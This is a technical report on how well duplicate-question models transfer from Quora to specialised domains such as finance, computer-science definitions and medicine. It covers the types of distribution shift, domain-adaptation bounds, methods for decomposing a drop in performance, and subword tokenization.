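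The best encoder's accuracy is 6.2 points lower on Fidelity's data than on Quora's. This slightly understates the loss, because the two datasets have different shares of duplicates. If the encoder had recognised duplicates and rejected other pairs at the same rates as on Quora, it would have scored about 75.1% on Fidelity's mix. The three encoders lose between 5.1 and 11.4 points of AUC, far more than chance would produce with this many pairs.

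String matching improves by 2.6 points of AUC on Fidelity's questions, where it has a higher AUC than any of the off-the-shelf encoders and an accuracy within 0.1 points of the best of them. Something about the in-house pairs therefore makes the encoders less useful without making shared spelling less informative.

Prashanth suggests that customers ask the same question in many ways and that their questions depend heavily on the domain. This pattern could also result from how Fidelity selected the pairs, which the paper does not describe. For example, if an embedding-based search had proposed the candidates, many of the non-duplicates would be pairs that embeddings tend to confuse, and this would not affect string matching in the same way.

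Fine-tuning BERT on Fidelity's pairs raised accuracy to 80.3%. Beside this result, the paper lists a Quora score for BERT, copied from elsewhere, of 72.1% accuracy and 89.3 F1. These two numbers are almost certainly swapped, since BERT's GLUE scores are 89.3% accuracy and 72.1 F1. As printed, they would mean that BERT is better at financial questions than at general ones.

With the swapped numbers corrected, BERT is nine points less accurate on Fidelity's questions, but it was trained on fewer than 3,757 in-house pairs. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on 5,000 Quora pairs, it scored 82.2% on GLUE's hidden test set, only two points above the Fidelity result.

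Those two test sets have different shares of duplicates, so accuracy is still a poor way to compare them. Balanced accuracy is fairer. It averages the share of duplicates caught and the share of other pairs correctly rejected, so any constant answer scores 50%. Fidelity's fine-tuned BERT has a balanced accuracy of 80.3%. For BERT trained on 5,000 Quora pairs, the published scores imply a value between 74% and 89%. So with similar amounts of training data, BERT may do no worse on Fidelity's questions than on Quora's.

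Some of the fine-tuned model's errors have little to do with finance. It failed to match "Can I short a mutual fund?" with "Can I short mutual funds?", and it treated a question about stocks that are easy to borrow as a duplicate of one about stocks that are hard to borrow. Other errors involve financial terms, such as failing to connect maintenance fees with management fees.

### Newer embedding models on financial text

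The encoders in Prashanth's test are older than BERT, and newer ones have trained on far more text. Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, compared seven more recent embedding models on MTEB and on FinMTEB, a benchmark they assembled from 64 financial datasets. They did not train the models on either benchmark. All seven scored lower on FinMTEB, by 4.4 points on average. The losses ranged from 0.9 points for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small to 8.6 for bge-en-icl.

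Financial sentences average 26 tokens, compared with 18 for MTEB's, so the financial texts might simply be harder. Tang and Yang tested this by sorting the datasets into groups of similar complexity, using four separate measures: how often GPT-4o mini answered wrongly, how difficult the text is to read, how unpredictable its words are, and how far apart grammatically related words are. Within each group, the models still did worse on the financial datasets.

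Tang and Yang also fitted lines relating performance to complexity and compared where the lines start. When complexity is measured by the distance between related words, the starting points differ by 0.30 on a performance scale from 0 to 1. That overstates the gap, because the lines appear to start at a distance of zero, which real sentences do not have. At MTEB's average distance of 2.49, the lines give a performance of about 0.56 for general text and 0.49 for financial text.

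The controls do not cover how closely the non-matching pairs resemble matching ones or how consistent the labels are, both of which matter a great deal in question matching. The average also includes tasks such as clustering and summarisation. For rating sentence similarity, the choice of model had a much larger effect than the domain (effect sizes of 0.79 and 0.11). For classifying pairs, the domain had the larger effect (0.63 against zero). But one of FinMTEB's sources for pair classification is a collection of news headlines in which the model has to compare class labels, and two headlines can share a label without meaning the same thing.

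Scores on the general benchmark may also be inflated, because developers sometimes train embedding models on the training portions of datasets that MTEB uses for testing. *mGTE* (2024), which describes a family of embedding models from Alibaba, lists MS MARCO, HotpotQA and FEVER among the training data, and all three are also in MTEB. If the seven models were trained similarly, some of the 4.4-point gap would come from that training.

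### Definitions from computer science

*PARADE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset in which judging a pair is supposed to require specialist knowledge. The pairs are definitions rather than questions, but the task is still to decide whether two short texts have the same meaning.

He and colleagues started with 3,813 technical phrases that were common in computer-science papers and looked them up on Quizlet, a website where students make flashcards. A card has a term such as "machine code" on the front and a definition on the back. For each term, they used an algorithm to cluster definitions with similar wording, then paired definitions from the same cluster. After they removed nearly identical pairs, 10,182 remained, each made up of two definitions of the same term.

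Forty computer-science students labelled the pairs, three students to each pair, on a scale from 0 (different concepts) to 3 (the same concept with the same details). A score of 2 meant the definitions differed only in examples or in details a specialist could infer, and the pair still counted as a paraphrase. A score of 1 meant an important detail differed or was missing, so the pair did not count. Under this rule, 47% of the pairs are paraphrases.

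He and colleagues then fine-tuned the large version of BERT separately on PARADE and on five general datasets. They also asked three college students from other subjects to study the labelling rules and 100 labelled examples from each dataset, then judge 100 new pairs from each. The table shows results for four of the six datasets. PIT-2015 contains tweets, and MRPC contains sentences from news articles. The balanced accuracies are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

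| | Pairs in the dataset | BERT accuracy | BERT balanced accuracy | Non-experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | about 404,000 | 90.8% | 90% | 74% |
| PIT-2015 | 18,762 | 90.1% | 83% | 90% |
| MRPC | 5,801 | 85.3% | 82% | 70% |
| PARADE | 10,182 | 73.6% | 74% | 62% |

BERT is 17 points less accurate on PARADE than on QQP. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, this is a difference in difficulty, because each model was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. The result does not measure how well a model trained on Quora would handle computer science, which He and colleagues did not test.

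The amount of training data probably accounts for some of the difference. PARADE has 7,550 training pairs, about 2% as many as QQP. MRPC is even smaller, and BERT's balanced accuracy on it is 82%, eight points higher than on PARADE and eight lower than on QQP. PARADE is still the hardest of the six datasets on either measure, but the gap between it and MRPC, which is similar in size, is half the gap between it and QQP.

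He and colleagues split PARADE by term, so no term in the test set also appears in training. This is stricter than a random split of pairs, because BERT can't learn in training what people usually write about the terms it is tested on. It may also lower BERT's score on PARADE relative to its scores on datasets with a looser split.

The non-experts scored 12 points lower on PARADE than on QQP, which supports the view that PARADE's definitions are harder to judge without specialist knowledge. With only 100 pairs per dataset, however, chance could produce a difference almost that large. The non-experts also did much worse on QQP than on the tweets, even though QQP needs no specialist knowledge. They had to guess how Quora's labellers would decide, as Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers did.

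Even the specialist students who labelled PARADE did not always agree with the final labels. Their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65. If that figure refers to the yes-or-no labels, a typical student agreed with the final label on about 83% of pairs. The independent reviewer cited by Theron agreed with Quora's labels at almost the same rate, 83.5%. BERT exceeds that rate on QQP but falls about nine points short of it on PARADE.

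When He and colleagues examined 277 of BERT's errors, they found specialised terms in 54%, a need for technical inference in 41%, and definitions that rely on examples in 28%. Abbreviations appeared in 11%, and numbers or equations also in 11%. At least one of these features appeared in 71% of the errors.

These counts do not show that the features caused the errors, because He and colleagues did not publish the same counts for pairs that BERT got right. Specialised terms are probably common throughout a set of computer-science definitions, and if 54% of the correctly judged pairs also contained them, their presence would not explain the errors. When He and colleagues replaced BERT with SciBERT, a version pretrained on scientific papers, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

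The choice of pairs in the dataset offers another explanation. The two definitions in a non-matching pair usually concern the same term and have similar wording, so the decision often depends on whether a missing detail is important. Such pairs would be difficult in any subject.

### Medical questions in a semantic cache

Specialised questions are not always harder. Gill, Cechmanek and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data*, found that a model trained on neither dataset scored higher on medical questions than on Quora questions. Most of the team work at Redis, a database company that sells semantic caching, and the others are at Virginia Tech.

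A semantic cache stores answers a large language model has already given. When a new question arrives, the software computes its embedding and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer, which is faster and cheaper than running the language model. A false match gives the user the answer to somebody else's question, so precision is especially important.

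The medical data come from *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions* (2020), for which doctors wrote one matching and one non-matching question for each seed question. In one non-matching pair, the first question is whether doxycycline can treat an ear infection, and the second is what side effects it has. Gill and colleagues used 2,438 of these medical pairs for training and 610 for testing, along with 323,491 Quora pairs for training and 53,486 for testing.

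The starting model, which they call ModernBERT, was already a general embedding model, not a raw pretrained one. The Hugging Face page for the finished model, *langcache-embed-v1*, lists its base as Alibaba's gte-modernbert-base.

Gill and colleagues rank all pairs by similarity and report average precision, the mean of the precision values at each duplicate's position in the ranking. The base model scored 76% on Quora and 92% on the medical pairs. Fine-tuning on each dataset raised these scores to 92% and 97%.

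The 16-point advantage for medicine is partly an effect of the data. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of duplicates, which is about 37% for Quora and 50% for the medical pairs. Ordinary precision shows how much this can matter. The base model's precision was 64% on Quora, or 64 correct matches for every 36 false ones. If half the Quora pairs were duplicates and the model's error rates stayed the same, the ratio would be

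(64 / 36) × (63 / 37) ≈ 3.0

Three correct matches for every false one is a precision of about 75%, close to the model's 78% on the medical pairs. The comparison is rough, because the model may have caught different shares of the duplicates in the two sets. It gives no sign that the model does worse on medical questions, and little reason to think they are much easier.

The model could have seen some of the test data during its earlier training. According to Hugging Face's *gte-modernbert-base* page, its training followed the method in *mGTE*. The training data listed in *mGTE* does not include a Quora dataset, but it does include large web crawls that may contain Quora pages. Any such exposure should have raised the Quora score, so it cannot explain why the medical score was higher. The list also includes titles and abstracts from biomedical papers, so the model was probably familiar with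 medical language.

Other general models also did well on the medical pairs. Gill and colleagues tested ten more, some from OpenAI, Amazon and Cohere and the others leading open-source models on the MTEB benchmark. The ten models' accuracy ranged from 80% to 87%, compared with 83% for the base model and 50% for always giving the same answer.

### What training on Quora does to medical matching

Neither Prashanth nor He and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on Quora and tested it on the medical pairs. Gill and colleagues did, so their results include all three scores needed to separate the difficulty of the pairs from the effect of unsuitable training. The table treats the changes they report as percentage points, which is how they describe their other results.

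| Fine-tuning | Precision on Quora | Precision on medical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 78% |
| Quora, one pass over the data | 84% | 82% |
| Quora, six passes | 86% | 70% |
| Real medical pairs | not given | 92% |

After one pass of training on Quora, the model's precision is only two points lower on the medical pairs than on Quora. This source drop understates what the model loses by not training on medical pairs. Training on them gives 92% precision, so the target drop is 10 points. The two drops differ because the model is more precise on the medical pairs than on Quora when trained on the same kind of pairs it is tested on. The target drop is also more reliable here, since it compares two models on the same 610 pairs and does not depend on Quora's share of duplicates.

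The 92% may be too high. Each seed question produced two pairs, and Gill and colleagues do not say that they kept the two together when dividing the data into training and test sets. If they split the pairs at random, about four in five test pairs would share their seed question with a training pair, which could raise the score, as in Chopra and colleagues' test. This problem does not affect the base model or the versions trained on Quora.

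Five additional training passes over Quora raised the model's score on Quora by two points but lowered its score on the medical pairs by 12, to eight points below where it had started. Gill and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data changes the parameters that stored earlier knowledge, so the network loses abilities. To limit the damage, they used a single pass and capped the size of each parameter update.

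Chance would not readily explain the eight-point loss, but it could explain the four-point gain after one pass. The model flags roughly 350 of the medical pairs as duplicates, so a precision near 80% has a margin of error of about four points. Precision also varies with the threshold, and Gill and colleagues do not explain how they set it for each model.

Ralev (2026) later wrote on Redis's blog, in *Introducing langcache-embed-v3-small*, that the company's Quora-trained model "often struggled to beat" open-source models such as gte-modernbert-base, which Redis had built it from. Ralev was promoting a replacement trained on more than eight million pairs and does not publish the comparison. Still, the remark suggests that the 20-point gain in precision on Quora did not carry over reliably to other questions.

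### Training on synthetic medical pairs

Few organisations have doctors available to write training pairs, so Gill and colleagues tried generating them. They used Qwen2.5, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to write new versions of about 25,000 published medical queries. They used one prompt to get two paraphrases that kept the meaning, and another to get two related questions on a different aspect of the topic. This produced about 35,000 labelled pairs without any human labelling.

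After fine-tuning on these pairs, the base model's precision on the real medical questions rose from 78% to 87%, its accuracy from 83% to 88%, and its average precision from 92% to 95%. Its precision was then two points higher than that of OpenAI's best embedding model (85%), but on 610 pairs that difference could be due to chance. Linq-Embed-Mistral, a much larger open model, still had a higher average precision, at 96%.

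The gain may come from learning the dataset's labelling rule rather than from medical knowledge. Qwen2.5 was prompted to write the same two things that the doctors had written, a rewording and a related but different question. Fine-tuning on these pairs could therefore have taught the model how this dataset distinguishes "same" from "related", which Quora's labels would not teach as well. Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs about cooking or travel, generated with the same instructions, would help test this. If they raised the medical score by a similar amount, the improvement would come mainly from learning the labelling rule.

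## What kinds of distribution shift could lower the score?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. When a bank uses a model fine-tuned on Quora's question pairs, several kinds of shift occur at once. The bank's customers ask about different topics and word their questions differently, matching pairs may be more or less common, and the bank may have its own rule for which questions count as the same. These shifts affect the scores in different ways, and a company can correct for some of them without labelling new pairs.

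### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be a pair of questions and y its label, "duplicate" or "not duplicate". The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of drawing that pair with that label. It can be written as a product in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y)

The joint distribution of question pairs x and labels y factors as p(x)p(y | x) or as p(y)p(x | y). In the first, p(x) describes which pairs come up, and p(y | x) is the labelling rule, the probability that annotators call a given pair a duplicate. In the second, p(y) is the share of duplicates, and p(x | y) describes what duplicates and non-duplicates look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines three kinds of shift from these factors.

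Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. The questions "poa" and "What is power of attorney?" would probably count as duplicates both on Quora and at Fidelity, but few people post a three-letter question on Quora. A model may get the pair wrong because its training data contained almost nothing like it.

Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. For example, a medical helpline and a public health forum might receive the same sorts of matching pairs (such as "What are the symptoms of flu?" and "How do I know if I have flu?") and the same sorts of non-matching pairs, but only 10% of the helpline's pairs match, compared with 37% of the forum's.

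Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same. A general website could reasonably keep one page for "Can I take ibuprofen while pregnant?" and "Can I take ibuprofen in the third trimester?" A hospital needs two answers, because the advice depends on the stage of pregnancy. The correct label can also change over time. "What is the 401k contribution limit?" and "What is the 401k contribution limit for 2025?" had the same answer in 2025 but not in 2026. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the similar example of a model trained before 2023 that still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain.

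Papers name these shifts differently. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new data, uses "label shift" for a change in p(y | x), which this report calls concept shift. It gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. If the input also names the product, the two reviews become different inputs, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. A bank could similarly state in the input which organisation's rule applies, but this helps only if the model has learned that rule.

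Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "label shift" only for problems in which the label determines the input. In question matching, either can come first. Quora's labellers read a pair and then judged it, but the doctors who wrote the medical pairs in Gill and colleagues' test started with the label and wrote questions to fit it. The 50% share of duplicates in that set is therefore a design choice, and the share may be far lower among patients' real questions.

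### How far label shift alone can move a score

The large version of BERT that He and colleagues fine-tuned on QQP had a recall of 88.9% and a precision of 86.6%. Given 1,000 pairs that include 370 duplicates, it flags 329 of the duplicates. Those 329 make up 86.6% of the pairs it flags, so it also flags about 51 of the 630 non-duplicates, or 8.1%.

Under pure label shift, these two rates stay fixed whatever the share of duplicates, π. The scores are then

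accuracy = 0.889π + 0.919(1 − π)

precision = 0.889π / (0.889π + 0.081(1 − π))

He and colleagues published the scores in the middle column below. The other two columns are original arithmetic from these formulas, not measured results.

| | 67% duplicates (as at Fidelity) | 37% duplicates (QQP) | 1% duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| Precision | 95.7% | 86.6% | 10% |
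| Positive-class F1 | 92.2 | 87.7 | 18 |

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the model's accuracies on the two classes, 88.9% and 91.9%, so label shift can't push it outside that range. If accuracy fell to 75% on a bank's questions, something else must have changed. Label shift affects precision far more. When only 1% of candidate pairs are duplicates, as can happen in live search, nine out of ten pairs the model flags as duplicates are wrong.

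Accuracy is stable here only because the model is about equally good at recognising both kinds of pair. By contrast, the XLNet embeddings in Chopra and colleagues' test caught about 99% of Fidelity's duplicates but correctly rejected only about 14% of the other pairs, according to the reconstruction from their published scores. The reported accuracy was 71% because Fidelity's data had a high share of duplicates. With Quora's 37% share, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 45%.

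Label shift can't explain Prashanth's results either. All three encoders had a lower AUC on Fidelity's questions than on Quora's, and AUC does not depend on the share of duplicates. So either the pairs within each label or the rule that assigns the labels must have changed.

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) compared two kinds of shift in a controlled experiment that did not use text. Varying only the share of each class in the training data changed test accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, while adding moderate noise to the inputs lowered it by about two points and stronger noise caused severe failures. These results depend on the ranges tested and are weak evidence of how much either shift would matter for questions.

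### Rare duplicates in live search

A question site has to compare each new question with all earlier ones, and almost none of those pairs match. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (Mussmann, Jia and Liang, 2020) builds a test of this kind from QQP. It uses every pair of its test questions, about 8.5 billion pairs, and counts a pair as a duplicate if Quora's labels link the two questions directly or through a chain of other duplicates. About one pair in 190,000 is a duplicate.

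BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on Quora's labelled pairs were 82% to 84% accurate on a test set with a near-even mix of duplicates and non-duplicates. On all possible pairs, none had an average precision above 2.4%. BERT's precision was 3% even at a strict threshold that let through only 20% of the duplicates.

Some of the drop in score comes from the rarity of duplicates. If one pair in 190,000 is a duplicate, a model that wrongly flags 8.1% of non-duplicates produces about 17,000 false matches for every true one. But the models also made mistakes that one would not expect from their benchmark scores. BERT confidently matched "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" with "How do I solve puberty problem?" Quora's non-duplicates are mostly questions on similar topics, so the models had seen few unrelated pairs in training. The kind of non-duplicate had changed as well as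 the proportion of duplicates, so this was not pure label shift.

Mussmann and colleagues then repeatedly chose new training pairs that the current model was unsure about. Average precision rose to 32.5% on the same test, where duplicates were just as rare. The better-chosen pairs probably account for much of that gain, although the new system also replaced the cross-encoder with an embedding model.

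Even the 82% to 84% on the evenly mixed test is below the usual benchmark score. Mussmann and colleagues attribute this to their stricter split between training and test data, which kept any two questions that Quora had paired on the same side. Their fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 91.5% on GLUE's own split and 84.4% on theirs, a drop of seven points even though both splits use Quora data.

### Why a fall in accuracy does not identify the shift

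Suppose BERT's accuracy falls from 90.8% on Quora to 75% at a bank. Covariate shift could cause this drop if the bank has more hard pairs. If BERT is right on 95% of easy pairs and 70% of hard ones, its scores imply that about 17% of Quora's pairs are hard, compared with 80% of the bank's. Concept shift could also cause the drop. If the bank's pairs are just like Quora's but the bank gives 19% of them the opposite label, regardless of whether BERT had them right, accuracy also falls to about 75%. In the first case BERT needs training on harder pairs, and in the second it needs to learn a different rule for labelling them.

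In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), a model that marks private information in documents scored 86.4% on its development data, mostly clinical records with some court cases, but only 42.5% on new judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. The developers thought a mismatch in the annotation scheme was the most likely cause, followed by the type of document and too little training data. They did not test these causes separately, and the drop remains unexplained.

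With unlabelled questions from the bank, an analyst could check whether p(x) has changed, but not whether the labelling rule has. Tasche (2023) explains that many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the same unlabelled data equally well, so the analyst has to assume a type of shift before estimating anything about the labels. With a random sample of labelled bank pairs, the analyst could count the duplicates and calculate the model's recall and false-positive rate. If both rates match those on Quora, label shift is enough to explain the change in score.

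A direct test for concept shift is to ask the bank's annotators to label a few hundred of Quora's pairs. The text is identical, so a difference in p(x) can't explain any disagreement. The result needs a baseline, however, because even the independent reviewer in the check Theron cites disagreed with about one Quora label in six. If the bank's staff disagreed with Quora on 19% of pairs, most of that could be ordinary noise. Having a second group of annotators with no connection to the bank label the same pairs would show how much. Neither Fidelity study reports such a test.

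### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from a source domain S, such as Quora, to a target domain T, such as a bank. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of classifier h in the two domains. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the inputs are distributed, but only in ways that could matter to the classifiers under consideration. Take any two of them, h and h′, and calculate how often they disagree in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest difference:

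d(S, T) = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains:

λ = min [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

The proof compares h with this best joint classifier, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target domain. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source domain by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement rate in the source domain is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

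Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled text. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the usual procedure. The researcher mixes examples from both domains, splits them in half, trains simple classifiers on one half to tell the domains apart, and measures their errors on the other half. If the best classifier has error rate e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it always identifies the domain correctly.

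Bank queries are probably easy to distinguish from Quora questions. A classifier that told them apart with a 10% error rate would give a divergence of 1.6 and add 0.8 to the bound, so the bound would allow almost any target error. Ben-David and colleagues say their plots of the bound are not meant as numerical predictions. They tested whether the bound at least ranks domains correctly, using Amazon reviews of clothing as the target and reviews of other products as sources. More distant sources led to higher error on the clothing reviews.

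Later results on text are mixed. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Text Classification via DistanceNet-Bandits* (2020) found that most measures of distance between domains correlated with how well a classifier transferred. *UDALM* (2021) found no such correlation for BERT across twelve pairs of domains, and the method with the lowest error barely reduced the distance.

λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled text. Suppose a bank has the same pairs as Quora but gives 19% of them the opposite label. The divergence is zero, but any classifier must be wrong about each relabelled pair in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 0.19. Ben-David and colleagues ignored λ in their experiment because a word like "excellent" is positive in a review of almost any product. They also note that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier.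 There is less reason to assume that λ is small for question matching, because organisations group questions by the answers they want to give.

### Splitting a drop into its parts

Labelled target pairs make it possible to go further than a bound. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in performance into three parts and need only enough target labels to evaluate a model, not to train one. Applied to question matching, their method would work as follows:

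1. Measure the model's error on labelled Quora pairs and on labelled bank pairs.
2. Train a second classifier to tell, from the questions alone, which source a pair came from.
3. Give the most weight to pairs that this classifier finds hard to place, since these are common to both sources.
4. Recalculate the error on each set with these weights.

Suppose the error is 9% on Quora and 25% at the bank. On the kinds of pairs common to both, it is 12% with Quora's labels and 20% with the bank's. The 16-point increase then divides into

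16 = (12 − 9) + (20 − 12) + (25 − 20)

The first 3 points of the drop arise because the shared pairs are harder than Quora's average, and giving such pairs more weight in training may help. The next 8 arise because the relation between pair and label differs, so the model would need new labels or information missing from the input. The last 5 come from pairs that are rare or absent on Quora, so the bank would need to collect and label more of them.

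Cai and colleagues demonstrated the method on census data. A model trained in West Virginia to predict who has a job was right for 70% of people there but 61% in Maryland. Their analysis attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and the label. They had deliberately left out education, which differs between the two states, and adding it brought accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained a model on a sample with too many people aged 25 or under. Reweighting the existing data raised its accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

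The method would be harder to apply to specialised questions. If the second classifier can nearly always distinguish bank pairs from Quora pairs, few pairs are common to both datasets, and the middle comparison has very little data. An analyst could describe each pair more coarsely, for instance by the model's internal representation, but then a concept shift may appear only because the description omits something important, as with education.

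*Early Detection of Misinformation for Infodemic Management* (2024) illustrates concept shift with an example in which articles with the same frequency of exclamation marks are more often fake in one domain than in another. But the full text of the articles might explain that difference, even if what counts as fake is the same in both domains.

The same caution applies to methods that identify concept shift by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for credit-risk models, first checks for changes in the mix of borrowers and for covariate shift, then attributes any remaining drop in performance to deterioration of the model itself, which is consistent with concept shift. The effect of any covariate shift that the earlier checks missed is therefore also attributed to the model.

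An average can also hide opposite problems in different groups of questions. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether either kind of shift has seriously harmed any sufficiently large subgroup, then looks for the input variables responsible. At a bank, abbreviations might cause some errors and a stricter rule about account types might cause others, and each problem would need its own correction.

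Methods that make two domains look alike can worsen concept shift. Cai and colleagues used satellite images of land use to examine one such method, which trains a network to represent both domains in the same way. It reduced the loss from unfamiliar inputs, but the loss from a changed relation between representation and label grew, and the network did no better overall. A question-matching model could fail in the same way if it learned to ignore a distinction that matters to the bank but seldom appears on Quora, such as the type of retirement account.

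### Gains from adaptation under different shifts

In *To Adapt or to Annotate*, Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2022) tested whether the type of shift predicts how much adaptation will help. They studied question answering, in which a retriever model finds relevant passages and a reader model produces an answer from them. They trained both models on Wikipedia-based questions and tested them on seven datasets from other sources.

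The first experiments varied contexts, answers and questions one at a time. Mixing passages from all the datasets into one collection lowered the best Wikipedia-trained retriever's accuracy on questions about Wikipedia by about 15 points, but lowered the reader's F1 by at most 3 points. The experiments on answers used fill-in-the-blank training examples, made by hiding names in sentences. Choosing the hidden names evenly across types instead of at random raised the reader's F1 on biomedical questions from 33.5 to 39.1, and matching the biomedical dataset's own mix of answers raised it to 41.3. Changing the questions from fill-in-the-blank to ordinary questions written by a model made little difference on average.

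Dua and colleagues classified the shift in each dataset by using 100 labelled examples to check how much better than a uniform guess the Wikipedia-trained models were at scoring passages and answers. The table shows the reader model's F1 for the six datasets they classified. They use "label shift" to mean a change in p(y | x), so it appears in the table as concept shift.

| Dataset | Shift | No adaptation | Better of two methods using unlabelled text | With eight target examples |
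|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | Concept | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Quasar-T (trivia) | Concept | 34.9 | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| Quasar-S (software) | Covariate | 10.2 | 21.8 | 34.2 |
| CliCR (clinical cases) | Both | 6.1 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| NewsQA (news) | Both | 18.6 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| SearchQA (trivia) | None | 34.6 | 38.8 | 37.7 |

Adaptation with unlabelled text raised F1 by an average of about 8.5 points on datasets with one kind of shift and 3.5 points on datasets with both kinds, which Dua and colleagues call full shift. The first average covers only three datasets and the second only two. They had found no shift in SearchQA and so expected little improvement, but it gained 4.2 points, more than the full-shift average and more than BioASQ gained.

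The gains under concept shift can be reconciled with the argument that unlabelled data can't fix it. The test measures how informative the Wikipedia-trained model's probabilities are, not whether the correct answer has changed, and a biomedical question usually has the same correct answer wherever someone asks it. The adaptation methods also got their labels from the text itself, by hiding a name and using it as the answer. A bank's web pages contain no comparable label for whether two customers' questions should get the same reply.

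Given eight examples from the target dataset, a large language model could write training sentences more like the target data. Scores then rose by 13 points on CliCR and 5 on NewsQA, more than they had with unlabelled text alone. The largest gain, 24 points, was on the software questions, although Dua and colleagues had expected examples to help most under full shift.

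## Do unfamiliar words and missing domain knowledge explain the failures?

When a model does badly on specialised questions, developers often blame vocabulary. This can mean either that the model may represent a rare word poorly because the software splits it into meaningless pieces, or that it may lack a fact about the word, such as that hypertension is high blood pressure. Splitting words this way seems to matter little in a pretrained model. Missing knowledge probably matters more, at least in medicine, although the main experiment supporting this explanation also changed other things.

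### How BERT splits a rare word

BERT's tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* how an algorithm builds such a vocabulary from the pretraining text. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly joins two existing entries into a longer one, choosing the combinations that best fit the text, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single entries. BERT's vocabulary comes from Wikipedia and books, so it contains "insulin" and "leukemia" but not "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

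The tokenizer splits "naloxone" into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e" by repeatedly taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the remaining letters. Similarly, "appendicitis" becomes "app", "end", "ici" and "tis", an example from *Pre-training technique to localize medical BERT and enhance biomedical BERT* (2020).

BERT has one starting vector for each piece, learned from all the words that contain it. Pieces like "na" and "e" occur in many unrelated words, so their vectors hold almost no information about opioids. The network's layers have to derive the meaning from the combination of pieces and the rest of the sentence, but the training text has few examples of a rare drug name. BERT's original pretraining exercise adds to the problem because it can hide only "xon", which BERT can predict from the spelling of the other pieces without learning anything about the drug.

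Acronyms are difficult for a different reason, which is that the same letters can have several meanings. "MS" means multiple sclerosis in a patient's question, but elsewhere it can mean Mississippi or a manuscript. Ordinary words can also have specialised meanings. In genetics, a "promoter" is a stretch of DNA that helps to switch on a gene, but in most other writing it is somebody who organises concerts or boxing matches. Adding words to BERT's vocabulary would not help with "promoter", because the vocabulary already includes it as a single entry.

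A model can recover the meaning of a word that its tokenizer splits badly. In *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023) examined PubMedBERT, which Gu and colleagues had designed with a vocabulary built from biomedical abstracts. Its tokenizer splits "neuromodulation" into neuromod-ulation, cutting through "modulation" instead of separating it from "neuro". When they averaged the starting vectors of the pieces, the nearest words included "immunomodulation", which has a similar split but concerns the immune system. When they used the network's final output instead, "neuroregulation" and "neuroexcitation" replaced the immune terms, although the tokenizer splits both differently from "neuromodulation", so the later layers had recovered the "neuro" part of the meaning.

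### The medical question pairs

The most direct test of medical knowledge in question matching comes from Curai, an online health service. McCreery, Katariya and colleagues published the first results in *Domain-Relevant Embeddings for Medical Question Similarity* (2019) and extended them a year later in *Effective Transfer Learning for Identifying Similar Questions*, the source of the medical pairs that Gill and colleagues used.

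The team drew 1,524 patient questions at random from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and asked doctors to write two new questions for each. The first had to keep the patient's intent but change the sentence structure as much as possible. The doctors could also change details that did not affect the answer, so a 22-year-old woman could become the writer's 26-year-old daughter. The second had to use similar key words but ask something for which the original answer would be "wrong or irrelevant". This produced 3,048 pairs, half of them matching.

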